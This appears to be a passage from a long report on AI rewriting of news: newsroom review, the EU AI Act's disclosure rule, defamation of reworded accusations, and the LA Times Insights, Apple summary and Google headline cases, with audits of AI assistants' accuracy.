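Most newsrooms still rely on human review as their main protection. Ramaa Sharma spoke in 2026 to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, and found this protection under strain. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead work on responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, described having to ask middle managers who were already fully occupied to take on AI governance too. Sannuta Raghu of Scroll, an Indian news site, said that staff get tired from going through text with a "fine-tooth comb" when they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing it. Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted output it expects them to review.

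The strain comes partly from the reason newsrooms use AI. Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* points out that AI is attractive mainly because fewer people need to handle each task, while review requires someone to handle it again. A newsroom that produces five times as many summaries with the same number of editors must review each one faster or leave some unreviewed.

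Reviewers may also trust the model too much. Sharma cites a working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave on "cognitive surrender", the tendency to defer to fluent and confident AI output. In three studies with 1,372 participants, people adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and became more confident. If editors behave similarly, they will check well-written rewrites the least.

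Reading one text at a time also makes patterns hard to find. James Fletcher, who leads responsible AI at the BBC, told Sharma that nobody can tell from a single translation whether a system overuses male pronouns, but that 10,000 would reveal it. The same is true of a model that tends to drop phrases such as "police believe". A newsroom could detect this tendency by comparing a large sample of rewrites with their drafts, in addition to checking each rewrite before publication.

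### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

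Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), matters of public interest include law enforcement and the administration of justice, so a crime report would normally count. The disclosure duty also applies to rewriting, such as a newspaper website's AI-generated summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. A news summary that a chatbot produces for one user is exempt because it has not been published. Readers must be able to see the disclosure when they first encounter the text, so a line in the terms of use is not enough.

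The guidelines came into force later than the law. In July, the European Commission (2026) approved their content but said they would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

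As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires AI output to be marked in a machine-readable form. The amendment did not delay the separate duty to disclose text.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives publishers a recognised way to show that they comply. The Commission has assessed the code as adequate, so the authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Publishers that don't sign it must show compliance another way. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to think a publisher has broken the rule can complain to the authorities.

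### Review that changes nothing

The European Commission defines human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, alter or reject the substance, and exercises this power in practice. Neither definition requires changes to the text, so an editor who reads a generated summary and publishes it unaltered may still have reviewed it. But spell-checking, automated review and "cursory editorial approval" don't count, nor does having another AI system edit an article before a person checks the grammar.

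Proving that a review took place is difficult because an unaltered text looks the same whether the editor spent half an hour on it or two seconds. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI at Czech Television and took part in the working groups on the code of practice, told the Reuters Institute how easy it is to leave the sources a model cites unopened. She doubts that the exception will work well in practice. The guidelines allow publishers to rely on professional standards as evidence, but having an editorial policy is not enough. A newsroom would have better evidence if it recorded who compared the summary with the article, which facts they checked and why they approved the summary.

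The exception also stops applying if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved the text. In the fourth variant of the warehouse story, the publisher would have to label the version shortened for the phone app or have someone review it again. Correcting a comma would presumably not count as substantive. But in the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, a grammar revision reversed a student's argument, so a publisher can't tell from the instruction to the AI alone whether the text needs another review.

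Editorial responsibility can belong to an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company, regardless of who wrote the text. The Commission also wants the responsible party's identity and contact details to be easy to find. This might be the most useful part of the guidelines for the man in the warehouse story, because he would know where to send his questions.

The rule does little about framing. A review must at least include fact-checking, and the guidelines also mention the trustworthiness of sources, but they don't mention whether accurate wording makes somebody seem guilty. An editor could check every fact in the shortened warehouse paragraph, publish it without a label, and comply with Article 50(4). If nobody had reviewed it, the publisher could comply by adding a label without removing the implication. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*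 treats these as transparency rules, and they don't set a standard for the text itself.

### How readers responded to disclosure

A label can protect readers from a slanted rewrite only if it affects how they judge the text. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues tested this in *When AI Rewrites the News* (2026), using an article about changes to FEMA, the American disaster agency. They had language models rewrite it in four ways, combining a neutral or extreme tone with balanced or one-sided framing. Of 180 participants in the United States, 45 read each version. After rating it, they learned that a language model had modified the article, saw the original, and gave their ratings again. Another 45 people read only the original.

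Before the disclosure, readers rated the four versions about as trustworthy as the original (averages of 5.20 to 5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.38). They also didn't reliably rate the one-sided versions as more biased. But both versions with an extreme tone provoked more disgust than the original, so changed wording can affect readers who don't recognise it as slanted.

The table shows the average ratings for trustworthiness before and after the disclosure:

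| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone, balanced | 5.27 | 5.49 |
| Extreme tone, balanced | 5.44 | 5.09 |
| Neutral tone, one-sided | 5.20 | 4.87 |
| Extreme tone, one-sided | 5.42 | 4.87 |

The paper's abstract states that disclosure "modestly improved trustworthiness", but the detailed results don't support this. An analysis that combined the ratings for bias, trustworthiness and balance found no reliable effect. In a separate analysis of trustworthiness alone, ratings fell by about 0.26 points. If disclosure made no difference, a change at least that large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. None of the changes for individual versions, including the rise for the neutral, balanced one, was statistically significant.

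Even the overall fall in ratings may have another cause. Participants had just seen the original article, which could have changed their ratings without any disclosure, and no group rated an article twice without being told about AI. The statistical test also treated the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers, some because AI had clearly generated them, which raises doubts about the quality of the responses. The study is therefore only weak evidence that disclosure reduces trust, and it offers none that disclosure increases it. For slanted rewrites, it matters more that disclosure had no clear effect on how biased the article seemed. Khatiwada and colleagues recommend telling readers what AI changed and what a human editor checked, which would at least give them something specific to look for.

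### Defamation and reworded accusations

A label would not normally protect a newspaper that published a false accusation. Defamation law differs between countries, but it generally covers statements that damage the reputation of an identifiable person. English courts ask what an ordinary, reasonable reader would take the words to mean, whatever the writer intended. Under the "repetition rule", a newspaper can't prove an accusation true just by showing that somebody else made it. There are exceptions, such as fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, but rewording an accusation is not one of them.

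English courts often distinguish three levels of accusation, following a 2002 judgment in *Chase v News Group Newspapers*. The wording affects what a newspaper has to prove if it wants to defend a report as true:

| Wording | Likely meaning | What the newspaper would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| "Former employee started warehouse fire" | He is guilty | That he started the fire |
| "Police suspect former employee of starting warehouse fire" | There are reasonable grounds to suspect him | That such grounds existed |
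| "Police look into former employee's movements before warehouse fire" | There are grounds to investigate him | That such grounds existed |

A model can move a sentence from one level to another by changing a few words. The shortened warehouse paragraph never accuses the man of arson, but a court could decide that it implies reasonable grounds to suspect him. The newspaper could not defend that meaning just by showing that each fact was accurate. The paragraph doesn't name the man, but he could still sue if people who know him would recognise him.

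Several people can be liable for the same defamatory sentence. English law has a defence for people who unknowingly helped to publish a defamatory statement, but the statement's author, editor and commercial publisher can't use it. In Italy, a 1948 law makes a publication's owner and publisher liable for damages together with the author when someone commits an offence such as defamation through the press. The criminal code also allows courts to punish an editor who negligently failed to prevent the offence.

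American law gives publishers more protection. Public figures have to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, while private individuals generally have to prove at least negligence. A reporter who didn't notice a model's change would therefore have a better defence against a senator than against a dismissed warehouse worker. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a quotation does not amount to knowing falsehood unless it materially changes the meaning. The reversed quotations in *Fair or Framed?* would easily count as material changes, but a public figure would still have to prove that the publisher knew about them or was reckless.

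Courts have also begun to rule on statements generated by AI. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and didn't publish it. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader would not have taken the statement as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the circumstances. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court attributed the claim to xAI itself.

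The two courts applied different laws to different facts. ChatGPT gave its summary to one journalist, who had reason to doubt it, while Grok's claim appeared publicly on a company account. A newspaper that printed ChatGPT's summary as news would be more like xAI, since its readers would not have seen the warnings. Neither decision was about a newspaper, so this is only a likely extension of them.

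### What the law leaves to the codes

Defamation law applies to implicit values only when they amount to a damaging claim about an identifiable person. "Her love for him became fatal" makes the killer seem less responsible, so he has nothing to sue over, and English and American law generally don't allow anyone to sue for defaming the dead. A court also couldn't find the word "tragedy" false. Other laws can restrict accurate reporting. In *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that people under criminal investigation generally have a reasonable expectation of privacy until the police charge them. That ruling protects information about suspects but doesn't require fair wording.

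There are good reasons for this limit: a judge who could order a newspaper to use more balanced wording would have great power over political reporting, and people often disagree about what balance requires. Journalists can accept stricter rules for themselves without giving the state that power. The Editors' Code covers "misleading or distorted information" as well as inaccuracy, and the British press regulator IPSO, which enforces it, can require a newspaper that breaks it to publish a correction. Italy's rules on reporting violence against women also cover wording that blames the victim.

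However, a regulator usually acts after someone complains, and readers see only the published version. They can't tell that a model has removed "several people" or changed "suspect" to "principal suspect", and if an editor has reviewed the text, the newspaper may not label it as rewritten by a model. The reporter still has the draft and could find the change in a minute or two if the newspaper shows them the final version before publishing it.

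## When a publisher or platform rewrites without the writer

Some generated text reaches readers before the writer has seen it. Since late 2024, Apple has summarized news alerts on iPhones, the *Los Angeles Times* has attached generated replies to its columnists' articles, and Google has put its own headlines on publishers' stories. Readers saw this text next to the name of a columnist, newspaper or broadcaster that had not written or approved it.

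### Generated replies to newspaper columns

Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the *Los Angeles Times*, launched a feature called Insights on 3 March 2025. In *A letter to readers*, Soon-Shiong (2025) presented it as an easy way to see other perspectives alongside an article's own. It was to appear on some articles labelled "Voices", a category for anything written from a point of view, including reviews, commentary and opinion columns. Readers who pressed a button saw a political label such as "Center Left", a summary of the article, and a list of "different views on the topic" with links to sources.

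Two outside companies supplied the technology. Particle, a news app maker, provided the political labels, and Perplexity, an AI search company, provided the summaries and opposing views. A label can mislead because it depends on where the software places the political centre, and an opposing view can misrepresent its source or fail to respond to what the columnist wrote. According to Matt Hamilton of the journalists' union at the paper, quoted by Futurism, the newspaper's editors checked neither the labels nor the opposing views before publication.

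Insights soon labelled a column by Matt K. Lewis "center-left", although he describes himself as a Reagan Republican. Lewis had written that cruelty was central to the second Trump administration. In Associated Press' *Don't like a columnist's opinion?*, he guessed that he got the label because he had criticised Trump, and thought it showed how little such labels mean.

AllSides, a company that sells ratings of media bias, checked 33 of the labelled articles and placed more than a third of them further left than Insights had. Its chief executive, John Gable, argued that this made the newspaper look more balanced than it was. AllSides has a rival product and had advised the newspaper until the month before the launch, so it isn't a disinterested judge. It also bases its ratings on the average judgement of Americans, which is a reasonable way to define the centre but not the only one. The disagreement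 shows that a label needs a stated standard, which readers don't get if they see only "Center Left".

The opposing views sometimes failed to address the columnist's argument. In *The end of the op-ed*, Walfisz describes a column in which the law professor Joan C. Williams urged Democrats to connect better with working-class culture. The opposing view from Insights was that "conceding" on issues such as LGBTQ+ rights could demoralise the party's supporters. But Williams had given an example of Democrats who changed their tactics while keeping their aim of full LGBTQ+ rights. Some activists might call that a concession too, but a reader who skipped the column would think she had recommended giving up the aim. Williams could easily have pointed this out if someone had shown her the reply.

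Insights was also inconsistent in attributing views. In reply to a column about the removal of LGBTQ+ symbols from government bodies, it attributed the opposing view to "conservative advocates". Another column compared the Trump administration with Nazi Germany. The reply, as Walfisz quotes it, was that Trump's actions "lack the systemic violence and ideological coherence of Hitler's regime". Many people would agree, but because the reply attributed this view to nobody, it reads as the newspaper's own rebuttal of its columnist.

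### The note about the Ku Klux Klan

On 25 February 2025, six days before Insights launched, the columnist Gustavo Arellano wrote about Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles that had removed four council members linked to the Ku Klux Klan a century earlier. The present council had not marked the anniversary. Arellano called the Klan's presence a "stain" on the city's history and wanted its leaders to learn from it, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Newspaper Owner’s AI Bot Defends KKK*. The newspaper later added Insights to the column, so Arellano could not have known when he wrote it that a generated reply would appear underneath.

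According to one note in the reply, local histories occasionally present the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement". Ryan Mac, a reporter at *The New York Times*, posted screenshots and wrote that the AI had "well, actually"-ed the Klan. Some readers cancelled their subscriptions. The newspaper removed Insights from the column but didn't answer Futurism's questions about why it had added or deleted the note.

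Arellano thought many critics had misread the note. According to Michael Davis's commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), Arellano replied that the software had not played down the Klan but had reported that some local accounts did, which was the point of his column. The complete note, as Davis quotes it, supports him because it ends with a criticism of those accounts, "minimizing its ideological threat". Associated Press journalists left these words out when they quoted the note, which made it sound much more sympathetic to the Klan. This change in apparent stance is similar to what they were reporting about the software.

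The note's placement was still misleading. It could have passed as a fair description of poor scholarship in a history of Anaheim, but it looked like an opposing argument when listed among "different views" beneath a column condemning the Klan. Software that has to find an opposing view for every column will look for one even when none is worth printing. Arellano also called the other two notes on his column "wildly out of context". One reported critics' view that attention to the Klan's past influence distracts from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city.

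### Objections and the owner's defence

Hamilton objected mainly to the lack of editorial checks, and said the tool risked "further eroding confidence in the news". Mariel Garza had resigned as editorials editor after Soon-Shiong blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris. She thought a "bias meter" insulted readers' intelligence and could offend the writers it categorised. Paul Thornton, the former letters editor, told the Associated Press that hiring more journalists would do more for the opinion pages. The media columnist Margaret Sullivan suspected the real aim was to push the newspaper towards Trump.

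PC Gamer's *The LA Times gives mealy-mouthed AI the last word* makes a different objection, that the generated views come after the column and the columnist can't reply to them. In reply to Lewis's column on deportation, for example, Insights mentioned supporters who wanted to address "a declared 'invasion'" at the border. The quotation marks around "invasion" suggest some distance from the word, but a human opponent who made this argument would have to defend it, and Lewis could challenge them.

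Soon-Shiong had defended the aim before the launch. He told Fox News in 2024 that an opinion section with only one side would be "an echo chamber", and he said in a later interview that people need to respect different opinions if the country is to "heal". He denied that he was trying to appease Trump. His arguments are reasonable grounds for publishing more conservative writers, which he also set out to do, but they don't explain why nobody should check the replies.

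Lewis said that the counterpoints on his own work were "very fair" and gave readers useful context. His praise carries more weight than the owner's because the counterpoints contradicted him. Generated replies are also cheaper than human ones. CTV News' *LA Times adds AI-generated counterpoints to opinion pieces* reports that the newspaper was losing readers and money and had cut many jobs. It could not have commissioned a human reply to every column, but it could have had an editor read three or four generated sentences, or published replies only where an editor thought there was a serious opposing case.

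The political labels are harder to defend than the opposing views. Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, argues that the labels make columns less persuasive by "increasing the cost of changing your mind". A conservative reader might accept an argument about housing but be less willing to accept it if it were labeled as the other side's. This is plausible but untested for Insights. The newspaper could have tested it by showing the label to a random half of readers and asking all of them what they thought of the argument.

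### What the disclaimer covers

The Los Angeles Times' page about the feature, *L.A. Times Insights*, was still online in July 2026. Its disclaimer says that the editorial staff did not create the analysis, that the analysis "makes no judgment" on the quality of the journalism or the viewpoint of an article, and that its only purpose is to give readers "additional perspectives".

The statement about the editorial staff is useful because it stops readers from attributing the generated views to the columnist, but it doesn't identify who is responsible for them. The company chose the suppliers, selected the articles and published the results on its own site. The Paris Charter holds outlets responsible for everything they publish, with no exception for content their journalists had no part in. Soon-Shiong's letter asked readers to report errors on the Insights page, which left them to check the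 content after publication, though few would know enough about Anaheim in the 1920s to do so.

The claim to make no judgement is true only in the narrow sense that "Center Left" doesn't mean a column is bad, and a list of opposing views doesn't mean they are right. The software still has to judge where a column stands before labelling it, and which opposing views are relevant before listing them. Listing those views also implies that they deserve a reader's attention. That is harmless in most political disputes, but it was what people objected to under Arellano's column.

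The *Los Angeles Times* published the generated views much as it would publish a short opinion article, except that they had no author to defend them. This use was not prescriptive, since nobody required Lewis or Arellano to adopt the views. The label "additional perspectives" makes it sound analytic, but analytic use needs somebody to evaluate the views. A researcher who generates ten versions of a sentence can discard nine, and the poor ones affect nobody. The newspaper's readers received a list from which nobody had discarded anything, and most of these readers knew less about the subject than the columnist did.

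Some readers could still use Insights to analyze a column. They have to press a button to see it, its claims link to sources, and they can reread the column with an objection in mind. Arellano compared it to the comments section, which readers can ignore. Insights would be more useful for analysis if it addressed the column's wording. For Lewis's article, it could show how a supporter of the policy would describe the same deportations without the word "cruelty", and which facts each description leaves out. Readers could then see what Lewis's choice of words contributed, whereas a list of opposing claims mostly shows them that other people disagree.

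### News alerts condensed by iPhones

Columnists at the *Los Angeles Times* could at least read what appeared beneath their work, but publishers could not see how Apple's notification summaries reworded their alerts. Apple introduced the summaries in the United States in October 2024 and in Britain that December, as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. If several alerts arrived from one app, the phone condensed them into a line or two and showed the result under the app's name and logo. The phone generated the summary after the alerts arrived, so the publisher could not check it first. Only a small icon indicated to readers that the words were not the publisher's.

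Several of these summaries were false:

| Publisher | Generated summary | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest |
| BBC News | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, was alive and in custody |
| BBC Sport | Luke Littler had won the world darts championship | He had won his semi-final |
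| BBC Sport | Rafael Nadal, a "Brazilian tennis player", had come out as gay | The story was about another player, who is Brazilian |

The first error changes a man's legal status, as the change from "suspected" to "principal suspect" did in the femicide study. An arrest warrant means that judges want him detained, not that anyone has detained him. The second error would be serious for any newspaper that printed it about a man awaiting trial. The rest of that BBC summary, on Syria and South Korea, was accurate, which probably made the false part more believable.

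The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024, and Reporters Without Borders called on the company to withdraw the feature. Apple replied publicly in January that the feature was still in beta, a test version. It encouraged users to report problems and promised an update to make it clearer when a text was a summary. But the BBC had not agreed to have its name used in the test, and a clearer label would not have corrected the false claim that Mangione had attempted suicide. Later that month, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and began italicizing the rest.

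The summaries returned in September 2025 with the iOS 26 operating system. Users now had to switch them on for news, and saw a warning that summarising could change the meaning of headlines. This is an improvement because people who never asked for summaries no longer get them. Someone with 30 alerts on a locked phone may well find a rough summary worth the risk. But the only way to check a summary is to open the original alerts, which takes the time it was supposed to save.

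Labels alone have limited effects. In the experiment reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people read a one-sided or two-sided article about a policy, with or without a label about AI. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had few broader effects. A general drop in trust protects poorly against errors like Apple's, because it makes readers doubt the accurate line about South Korea as well as the false one about Mangione.

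### Headlines that publishers didn't write

Google's rewritten headlines matter because readers use headlines to decide whether to open a story. In late 2025 the company tested generated headlines in Discover, a personalised feed in its phone app, and in January 2026 it made them a regular feature. One of them, "US reverses foreign drone ban", promoted a *PCMag* article that reported the opposite, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO*. Google says these lines are titles for trending topics, not new headlines for individual articles. But readers who see the line above a *PCMag* article can hardly be expected to know the difference, and it would be just as false as a topic title.

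Google also tried generated headlines in its search results. In March 2026, the technology site *The Verge* reported that its headline "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" had become "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google said a language model had generated the new headline from text on the article's page, but it still changes who is at fault. The original makes fun of Microsoft, while the replacement doesn't name the company and blames marketing teams, which readers could take to mean the whole profession. The change is trivial here but would be serious in a crime headline.

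*The Verge* objected that its staff work hard to write accurate, interesting headlines that aren't clickbait, and that Google was denying them the right to present their own work. Jessie Willms, who helps run a newsletter about search for journalists, called the practice "extremely frustrating" because the public already has many reasons to distrust news organisations. Her colleague Shelby Blackley said it felt as if "all control is being taken away".

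Google told Columbia Journalism Review that its search engine had used automated systems to produce titles for many years, and that the new version was a small experiment meant to match titles better to what people were searching for. That aim has some merit, since a headline written for a newspaper's own front page may be obscure in a list of search results, and a plainer title can help people find the article. But choosing an existing line from a page is different from writing a new one, because somebody at the publisher wrote the existing line. As of April 2026, Google still showed generated headlines in Discover. It had no plans to introduce the search feature generally, though it expected to run similar experiments.

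A better argument for rewording headlines than convenience is that less loaded language might make people more open to the other side's journalism. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested this. In one experiment, conservatives read ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. These were the ten that conservatives in a pilot study had trusted least out of 20. Each headline appeared at random either in its original form or with emotive and moralising words replaced by a language model. Participants rated how trustworthy the headline was, whether it told the whole story, and how willing they were to consider its perspective.

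Overall, the paper reports that such interventions made people more receptive across party lines, but that language models overestimated how well they would work. If Google's headlines had this effect, some people would read articles they now avoid, which is much the same benefit Soon-Shiong wanted from Insights. That benefit would not justify replacing a columnist's headline without permission, since the columnist may have chosen a moral word because the argument is a moral one. A platform could offer the calmer version to the publisher and let an editor decide. The models' overestimates are a reason to test reworded headlines on readers before using them, rather than rely on another model's prediction.

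### When an assistant retells the news

An AI assistant that answers a question about the news goes further than Apple or Google did in these cases, because it may combine several publishers' reports into a text that none of them wrote. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* found in 2025 that 7 percent of people who follow news online used such assistants for news every week, as did 15 percent of those under 25. Users can ask follow-up questions, get a short account of a complicated story, and read about events covered only in languages they don't know.

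The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC measured the quality of these answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They checked each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 31 percent of answers had serious ones, such as a missing or misleading attribution. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20 percent of answers, and some answers had both kinds.

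The 45 percent figure counts answers with poor attribution as well as those with false statements, so it is not the share of answers that misinformed people. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, more than twice the rate of the other assistants, and sourcing explains most of the difference. The journalists had a reason to be strict, because they were assessing how companies that compete with them for readers used their own organisations' work. The answers came from free versions of the assistants in the early summer of 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often the much stronger models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

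An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, bears more directly on changed wording. The BBC gave four assistants access to its website and asked them 100 questions about the news. Of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles, 13 percent were altered or did not appear in the article. In an answer about the Middle East that cited the BBC, Perplexity described Iran as having shown "restraint" and Israel's actions as "aggressive", words the BBC's reporting had not used. Both words express a judgement about a party to a war, and the citation made that judgement look like the BBC's.

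The broadcasters also commissioned a survey of British adults, who tended to hold both news providers and AI developers responsible for errors in generated summaries. A publisher can therefore lose trust over a sentence it never saw. It can publish a denial, as the BBC did about Mangione, but it can't direct that denial to the people who read the false version. Apple and Google know which phones displayed a summary or headline, or could design their systems to record it, so they are much better placed to send a correction.
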